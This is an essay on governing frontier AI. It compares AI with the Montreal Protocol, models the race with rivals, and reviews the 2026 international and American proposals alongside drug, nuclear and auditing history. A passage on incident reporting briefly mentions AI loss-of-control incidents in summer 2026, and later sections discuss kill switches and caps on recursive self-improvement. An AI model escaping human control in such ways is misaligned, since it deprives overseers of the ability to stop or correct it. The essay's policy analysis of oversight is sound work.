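A chlorine atom from a CFC is free again after it breaks down ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer screens out radiation that causes skin cancer, and CFCs from any country thin it over every country.

Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the American government banned CFCs in nearly all of them. This was cheap because manufacturers could use other gases or a simple pump. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while the European Community made smaller cuts. The national bans helped but could not solve the problem. World production fell for a few years, then rose again as people used more CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning electronics.

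In 1985 three British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic base had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were responsible, and the aircraft measurements that largely settled the question came too late for the negotiators to use.

American producers had meanwhile changed their position. DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, had fought regulation for a decade and wound down its search for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 an industry alliance that included DuPont accepted international limits. Environmentalists were suing the American government to make it regulate further, and the companies preferred a treaty that would also bind their European competitors. DuPont thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but they would cost more than CFCs, so customers would buy them only if governments restricted CFCs.

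Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty would take effect only when countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption had joined. Members then had a year to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later rules covered exports and products such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out to sell cheap CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers.

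Trade rules were not enough to persuade China and India to join. Both wanted refrigerators for hundreds of millions of homes and had done little to cause the problem. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 rich countries also agreed to a fund that would pay the extra cost of converting factories, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which they did. The fund's committee, on which rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats, has since approved more than $4 billion.

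Later amendments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances that the treaty bans. In 2022 a UN scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Some of the replacement gases strongly warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

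National governments had to carry all this out. American customs officers spent much of the 1990s chasing smugglers who brought in cheap CFCs through ports such as Miami. The fund paid for small offices in more than 140 developing countries to license imports and report on them. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, although countries reported making almost none. Scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Foreign scientists could detect the cheating, but it took Chinese inspectors to close the factories, and emissions soon fell.

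### Why AI is harder

A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer build frontier AI models or the chips for them. That concentration helps countries reach an agreement, but most of the other differences between AI and CFCs make one harder.

DuPont could replace CFCs with a different gas and sell it to the same customers, but an AI company has no safer model that is equally capable. CFCs also had little military value apart from some specialised uses, whereas armies want AI that can find targets and break into networks. American officials estimated in 1987 that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country did it, but few governments believe the same about slowing down AI.

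Verification may be the hardest part of an international agreement on AI. CFCs leave traces in the air that any country can measure. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its power supply, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. To tell which use it is, inspectors would need access to the computers, and companies and armies would worry about spies.

Rivals have agreed to limit a military technology before. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, one of Verity Harding's examples, bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it during the Cold War, although it did not provide for satellite inspections. Neither country gave up much, because a missile on the ground was cheaper to maintain and more accurate than a bomb in orbit, and an American test in 1962 had shown that a nuclear explosion in space can wreck everyone's satellites.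 The treaty is now under strain. In 2024, the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites.

This precedent suggests starting with uses of AI that neither side much wants. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would give up far more by promising to stop building more capable models.

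### If we slow down, they will win

The usual objection to restraint is that it hands the lead to a rival. The objection is logically sound if the payoffs look like these, where higher numbers are better for the country making the choice:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country restrains** | 6 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 8 | 4 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer mutual restraint (6 each) to a race (4 each).

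Now suppose that racing is also dangerous to the country that does it, because hurried developers are more likely to lose control of a model or let thieves steal it. If this costs 3 points on average, racing brings only 5 or 1. The country should then restrain itself if it expects its rival to do the same, and race otherwise. With q as the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is better when

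6q > 5q + (1 − q),

which means when q is above one half. Inspections that raised a government's confidence in its rival from 40% to 60% would change its best choice, even if its aims stayed the same. So people who disagree about the race are often disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, and about how far anyone can check what China does.

A country also has choices other than racing and stopping. Protecting model weights from theft makes a model safer and preserves a lead. A country that is three months ahead can spend a month on testing and still be ahead. Even without a treaty, a country can pass a law to stop its own companies from undercutting one another on safety.

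Claims about a rival's strength deserve some suspicion too. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which turned out to have only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. China also shows some restraint in the AI race. It reviews chatbots before release and has held back self-driving cars. But those restrictions would hardly slow a military programme. If AI gave one side a decisive military advantage, a government that couldn't verify its rival's restraint would have good reason to keep developing it.

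### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing with independent evaluators, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

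Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission initially signed the appeal. By early November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Hallas's *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (2026) reported that the United States did not join. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries responsible for most of the world's CFC consumption had joined, whereas the appeal's original signatories host almost none of the leading AI developers. They do have some leverage through the European market and ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

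The next day Donald Trump told the UN that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. His administration had already rejected global governance of AI in June, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to see AI "through the lens of opportunity" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new oversight bodies at their December summit in Miami.

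One democratic objection to a world AI body is that voters could not remove its officials. Another is that a government that secretly ignored its rules could use it to hold back more honest rivals. The proposed institution would at first have a much narrower role, but a body with the power to stop a dangerous project could also abuse that power.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went to the UN that week to ask for the oversight Trump was rejecting, Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). This resembles DuPont's change of position in 1986, except that DuPont faced a serious threat of stricter regulation at home. China does not oppose international oversight under the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A country that is behind can take that position more easily because it loses less from a slowdown. On 9 November,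 several governments and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to go further when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

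1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which could help small states that can't afford their own testers. But Britain intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Americans acted first on CFCs, banning most spray cans that used them nine years before the treaty. Britain could also act first on AI, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

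Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block it. A coalition without them might copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rules by refusing to buy AI from companies that rejected inspection. But the protocol's members included the main CFC producers, while this coalition would cut itself off from most of the best models.

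### Does rivalry build a stronger state?

Governments that can't agree on common rules may compete harder instead. Many now want "sovereign AI", the ability to develop AI with their own computers, data, workers and companies. In *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, Wang (2025) argues that this competition makes states stronger because leaders build institutions to keep up with rivals, much as Charles Tilly thought preparing for war strengthened states in early modern Europe. Wang rated four countries on four kinds of capacity: coercive (authority to direct companies), extractive (raising money and data), delivery (providing things such as research networks and training) and informational (gathering information for policy).

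| | Coercive | Extractive | Delivery | Informational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Very strong | Very strong | Very strong | Strong |
| **France** | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| **Brazil** | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| **Singapore** | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The pattern broadly fits, since the United States sees China as a dangerous rival and Brazil has no comparable one. But Wang chose four countries where capacity had grown, so the study can't show how often rivalry fails to build it. The study also leaves out China. The American score for raising money includes Stargate, a data-centre venture of up to $500 billion led by private companies, which reflects their wealth more than the government's ability to tax or spend.

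The scores also don't measure whether a state can check what its companies do. The American government has tightened chip controls and launched the Genesis Mission, while its testing centre remains small. Rivalry gives a government a reason to block competitors and help its own companies, but inspecting those companies can look like slowing them down. Brazil did best at gathering information, though it faced little rivalry. It created a national AI observatory and a centre for algorithmic transparency, which are closer to what oversight needs.

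Sun and Chen (2025) found a different pattern in *Destined for Balance?*, a study of eight countries. Rich states with weak AI research tended to concentrate control over AI in central government. Eight countries are too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation.

### Can a country have democracy, control and competitiveness?

In *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato describes an "AI trilemma". He thinks no major power has combined democratic accountability, public control of essential technology and technological competitiveness. The United States has elections and the best companies, but its government depends on those companies for security, and they depend on the government for subsidies and protection. China has competitive companies and firm state control, but no democracy. Europe has democracy and ambitious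 rules, but it buys most of the technologies it regulates from abroad.

This describes the three powers fairly well, but in a trilemma, something must prevent anyone from having all three. In the economists' trilemma, a country can't combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest rates, because investors would move their money wherever it earned more until the country could no longer keep its exchange rate fixed. Nothing similar stops a democracy from owning a good data centre. The American military built GPS and still runs it with money that Congress votes each year. GPS is publicly controlled, answerable to an elected government, and good enough that phones worldwide rely on it.

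AI differs from GPS mainly in that private companies developed it first and now spend far more on it than governments do. Catching up would be expensive, and a state that controlled the best models might use them against its own citizens, as the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic made easy to imagine. These are serious reasons to hesitate, but they don't make the combination impossible. Fortunato himself treats the concentration of power over AI as a political choice rather than an inevitable result of the technology. Public control also doesn't require ownership. The Rural Electrification Administration owned few power lines, but it decided who could borrow money to build them and on what terms.

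## What would a democracy have to build to govern AI in time?

The Rural Electrification Administration could set sensible conditions for its loans because people in cities had been using electricity for decades. Governments rarely know that much about a new technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. People can easily change a young technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s a British royal commission thought its worst nuisance was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time anyone understood smog, millions of people lived in suburbs reachable only by car.

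### Decisions that people can undo

Collingridge advised governments to prefer options whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, since he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A large nuclear plant can take ten years and billions of dollars before anyone learns whether it was a good idea. Several small power plants might produce slightly more expensive electricity, but a government that builds them one at a time can change its plans.

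Suppose a tax office gives its casework to an AI system and considers keeping 100 experienced officers who could take the work back. They would cost $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. If the system fails, recovery will cost $50 million with those officers and $200 million without them. With p as the probability of failure, keeping them is cheaper when

50 + 50p < 200p,

which means when p is above one third. Collingridge distrusted sums like this, because people who don't know a technology's effects can't put a number on p. But the sum does show what an official who wants to dismiss the officers has to believe.

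Governments and developers can keep other decisions about AI reversible too. A developer can offer a model through its own website for some months before publishing the weights, because published weights can't be withdrawn. Ministries can sign contracts that let them change supplier, and licences can expire unless the developer provides new evidence. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that include giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In recursive self-improvement, a model designs its own successor without human input. Collingridge's reasoning supports such a cap, because engineers would struggle to correct a system that none of them had designed.

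Laws can be hard to undo as well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits leaves people exposed. The report defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That approach is reasonable for harms that start small, but to prevent a catastrophe, a government has to decide beforehand who must prove what.

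### Who has to prove that a medicine is safe

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison, and had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required the company to test its medicines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label called it an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

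Congress responded in 1938 by making companies show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA the month before, thought the evidence of safety was poor. Each time she asked for more evidence, the FDA's 60-day review period began again. She was still asking in November 1961, when German doctors linked the drug to babies born with missing or malformed limbs. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 are known to have been harmed in the United States, where the company had given doctors more than two million tablets for "experimental" use.

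The 1962 amendments abolished automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide without the efficacy requirement, but it led expert panels to review about 3,400 products that had reached the market since 1938. By 1984 the FDA had judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

Proof takes time, and patients can die while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. His figures probably overstate the law's effect, since the decline had already begun. Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The agency hired hundreds of reviewers and roughly halved its approval times. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that faster access to drugs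 had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA later withdrew at 56,000 years at most.

Companies still had to prove the same things after 1992, so much of the earlier delay had come from applications waiting for review. But in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA economists disputed their data.

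Congress also shifted the burden of proof to drug makers before scientists had agreed on what counted as proof. The FDA did not spell out what made a trial "adequate and well-controlled" until 1970. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to make a case for safety now and let a regulator refine the standard case by case, although the first applicants would have to guess what the regulator wanted. Drug regulators are known to be biased towards caution, because people blame them for a drug that kills but seldom for one that arrives late. Somewhat more caution makes sense for AI, because a medicine mostly endangers the patients who might benefit from it, whereas a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people who never used it.

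### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear weapons programme, to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from it. These aims conflicted whenever a safety rule made reactors more expensive. In 1957 Congress capped total compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million, most of it from taxpayers, because companies would not build reactors while they faced unlimited damages.

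By the late 1960s, some engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling in large new reactors would work if a main pipe broke. The commission discouraged them from saying so, and their doubts became widely known only at public hearings in 1972. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, shared their concern. He later recalled that Chet Holifield, a congressman on the committee that oversaw the commission, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg had lost his post by the end of 1973.

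Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, with its own research office, and another agency took over promoting nuclear power. The regulator no longer had to defend the industry it inspected, but it inherited the old commission's staff and many of their habits.

In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer and a government inspector both warned that it could happen again. In March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half the reactor's core melted. A presidential inquiry found that the regulator had no systematic way of learning from such events and that some of the old commitment to promoting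 nuclear power had survived.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answers for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity reactors produce, and critics now more often accuse it of excessive caution. Companies completed very few new reactors under its rules, though high interest rates and weak demand also ended many projects. In 2024 Congress told the commission not to restrict the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily.

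It would still be worth separating the regulation of AI from its promotion. The American testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, and the EU's AI Office has units that promote AI and one that checks its safety. But a separate regulator also needs people who read incident reports and have the authority to act on them.

### What the American proposals would require

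Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, surveys current proposals in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). She wants Congress to write precise duties into law instead of leaving them to an agency. One reason is that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law.

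Several of the proposals are less advanced than her survey might suggest. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is an outline on which its sponsors are still seeking comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Newsom's plan is a set of recommendations. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026). Kornbluh credits Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar with a proposed ban on recursive self-improvement. The bill Sanders unveiled in September goes much further and would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders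 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Every mechanism in these proposals needs skilled people, and somebody could bend each of them to their own purposes.

| Mechanism | Staff and knowledge it needs | How somebody could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | Scientists able to judge a developer's case and reject it | Developers write the standard or hire the reviewers away |
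| Licensed auditors | Officials able to repeat some of the auditors' tests | Developers choose auditors who pass them |
| Incident reports | Analysts who can recognise a pattern and demand logs | Developers lobby for a narrow definition of an incident |
| Shutdown duties | Officials on call day and night who know what depends on a model | Politicians threaten companies they dislike |
| Liability | Judges and expert witnesses able to trace harm to a model | Developers obtain caps and exemptions |
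| Independent funding | Accountants able to check a developer's revenue | The regulator comes to need the industry to grow |
| Automatic default rules | Drafters able to write a workable rule in advance | Lobbyists obtain a default that rewards delay |

The proposals differ over who should define safety. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other campaign groups asked Senate leaders to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. According to Kornbluh, Senator Mark Kelly wants technical, security and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, and to publish them within six months. That deadline is ambitious, given that the FDA took eight years to define a proper trial.

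The agencies would also recruit from a very small pool of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has moved to California's emergency services office and another to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Regulatory staff who expect to work for a developer next year have a reason to be lenient with it, though moves like these don't prove that anyone has been compromised.

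### Auditors and the people who pay them

California has gone furthest in preparing for AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for auditing organisations and another that creates a registry of auditors (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version of the first law, SB 813, that gave two of the seven seats on the standards commission to businesses that develop or use AI. The commission would have to form by July 2027 and review its standards at least once a year. An auditor with a conflict of interest could lose its registration, but nobody would be liable merely for failing to meet a standard. The other five members could outvote the two from industry, though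 those two may well know more about the technology than most of the others.

The committee's analysis also describes a proposal from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Outsiders would test the most powerful models, and the regulator could block their release. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and could publish their disagreements with it. But the FAA has a mixed record. It delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

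An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned each factory an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

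Kornbluh reports that the SAFE AI outline would also have the government assign testers, who would check models before release or broad internal use. California's AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act* (2026). The Indian reform might work less well for AI, because two competent teams can test the same model and find different dangers, whereas a second engineer can measure smoke again and get roughly the same answer.

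### Reports, shutdowns and lawsuits

AB 1 would also make developers report loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The office that receives the reports could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to obtain information about it. This would clear up much of the confusion over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not ensure that anyone acted on the reports, as Davis-Besse shows.

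Kornbluh describes the AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, as a duty to keep a working off switch. The bill would also let the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a developer to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who now chairs the House Democratic caucus, wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets.

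A switch can stop a model that runs on its developer's computers but not a copy that someone has downloaded. The official who uses it also needs to know which hospitals and banks would lose a service they depend on. Since all three officials work for the president, a government could easily use the switch to punish a company. A short time limit on each order and a quick hearing before a judge would reduce that danger without slowing the first response.

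Liability needs the fewest officials, because victims enforce it. The SAFE AI outline would make developers liable for injuries they could reasonably have foreseen, according to Kornbluh. She would also let citizens sue to enforce safety rules, which gives the public some protection if a regulator stops enforcing them. Exemptions are the weak point. Anthropic's draft bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A high threshold keeps a law focused on catastrophes, but it also excludes smaller accidents that could give warning of one.

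States could act where Congress doesn't, and the SAFE AI outline would let them go further than federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a rival House draft would instead override state AI laws for three years. A single national rule would be simpler for developers. But if it proved weak, no state could try a better one during those years, so Collingridge would probably have objected.

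### Money and missed deadlines

A regulator whose budget depends on an annual vote is vulnerable to legislators who favour the industry. A proposed California ballot initiative would have funded an AI safety commission by charging developers up to 0.5% of their revenue from the state. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A developer earning $2 billion in California could pay $10 million, as much as the federal testing centre's budget.

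Kornbluh's model for independent funding is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress. This protected the bureau from hostile legislators but not from a hostile acting director, who in February 2025 declined the next transfer of money and ordered staff to stop most of their work.

She proposes a default rule that takes effect automatically if an agency won't act. By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the Environmental Protection Agency, which kept missing deadlines for hazardous waste rules. That year Congress passed a law that would ban, in stages, companies from putting listed wastes in the ground unless the agency set treatment standards by fixed dates. Chemical companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay now needed the agency to finish, and it completed the last group of standards on time in May 1990.

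The drug law of 1938 had the opposite default, since a company could sell its product if the FDA did nothing. For AI, a strict default might bar anyone from releasing a model above a certain level of ability until a standard exists. This would give developers a reason to lend the agency their expertise, but also to press for any standard, however weak. A milder default could require the best safeguards that any leading developer already uses, which companies would at least know how to implement.

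### Is procedure the problem?

Even a well-funded regulator has to hire people, buy equipment and make rules, and the American government often does these things slowly. Jennifer Pahlka, a deputy chief technology officer under President Obama, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that the government has accumulated so many procedures that officials can follow all of them and still fail. Most of these procedures once had a good reason, but managers rarely remove any, and officials get into more trouble for violating one than for delivering a useless service.

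One of her examples is Jack Cable, who at 17 won a contest to find security flaws in Air Force websites. When he applied for a job at the Pentagon, personnel staff rejected his résumé because it didn't match their wording, and one of them suggested he spend a year selling televisions. An AI regulator that hires this way will not get the people it needs, whatever its budget.

Vaheesan and Callaci accept that some restrictions are excessive, such as zoning rules that keep poorer people out of rich suburbs. But they think the fear that democracy is too slow to compete with China repeats a mistake of the 1930s, when some Americans wondered whether fascism worked better. They also point to how quickly the Trump administration has built detention centres over local opposition and expanded surveillance. Procedures that delay a railway can also delay detention centres and surveillance, and reformers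 who remove those procedures can't choose which governments will later act without them.

Much of this disagreement arises because people are talking about different procedures. Filtering résumés by keyword gives the public no say, so a government could drop it without weakening democracy. The 1992 reform of drug approval also shows that an agency can sometimes halve its delays by hiring enough people, while keeping every requirement.

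The real conflict between Pahlka and her critics is over procedures that let outsiders comment on a decision or challenge it in court. Companies often use these procedures the most. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the agency proposed a rule, industry had on average 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public-interest groups did. Another round of comments would not fix that imbalance. A jury of randomly chosen citizens with its own advisers, or public money for groups that can't afford lawyers, would come closer to the participation that Vaheesan and Callaci want.

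*Governance Beyond State Capacity* (Chamlee-Wright and Matzko, 2026) questions whether the state should do the work at all. In June 2026 Google's Android system used the motion sensors in people's phones to detect the start of an earthquake in Venezuela, and warned 11.4 million users about two minutes before severe shaking. Governments had provided nearly all such warnings for decades.

Private systems fail too, and the public may hear of it late. When an earthquake killed tens of thousands of people in Turkey in 2023, Google's alert system badly underestimated its strength. It sent only 469 of its most urgent alerts, though about 10 million people could have received one. Google published the details more than two years later. A government agency might have failed as badly, but parliament could have summoned its director.

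Chamlee-Wright and Matzko also argue that regulators displaced the customs of Maine's lobster fishers in the 1990s by capping the number of traps they could set, and that lobster numbers collapsed until local control returned. The cap seems to have encouraged people with few traps to set more. But Maine's recorded catch roughly doubled between 1990 and 2000, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse. Local control also depended on a 1995 state law that let fishers elect councils and gave legal force to the rules they agreed on. Private boiler inspectors eventually worked under a similar arrangement, and it would suit AI auditors as long as the state kept enough expertise to tell when the auditors were wrong.

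### AI inside the government

A government could perhaps build capacity faster by using AI. In an essay for ARI, a contributor to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* recommends that an official formally approve every high-stakes decision after the AI system explains its reasoning.

An official's approval means little if they have no time to think. Someone who must approve 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will soon learn to approve them automatically. The Dutch officials who checked risk scores for childcare benefits couldn't see why a family had scored highly. A better safeguard would be to have officials decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answers, and then compare their decisions with the system's.

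AI is a safer choice for work that helps people decide. Researchers at Stanford used a language model to search San Francisco's laws for reports that the city had to produce. They found about 500, and the city attorney proposed dropping or changing more than a third. Pahlka complains about this kind of clutter, which is tedious to find by hand. The British government has tested a tool that sorts responses to public consultations. On one Scottish consultation with more than 2,000 replies, it identified nearly the same themes as officials did. An AI regulator could use similar tools to read incident logs, but it would need to check the tools carefully, especially if they came from a company it was investigating.

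The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI can replace the bureaucracy. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they class large language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as "social technologies", systematic ways of reorganising relations between people, and argue that it is a mistake to see the models as independent minds in the making. A model connects its user to the many people who wrote the text it learned from, though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Introducing a model into a ministry therefore adds new relations between people to the existing ones, and Farrell and Shalizi expect the result to be messy and hard to predict.

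On this view, a benefits office processes information and also settles who may decide a claim, which facts count and where a claimant can appeal. If AI takes over the processing, somebody still writes its instructions, chooses its data and answers for its mistakes, but that person may be harder to find than a clerk was.

Farrell and Shalizi say language models only loosely approximate human reasoning, which understates what current systems can do, since some now do original security research. An office whose AI reasons better than its staff could probably manage with far fewer people. But their main point doesn't depend on the models being weak. If a tax office's AI and a taxpayer's AI disagree about what the law allows, making both smarter won't necessarily produce agreement, because they work for people who want different things. Somebody with legal authority has to decide, and the taxpayer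 has to be able to find out who did.
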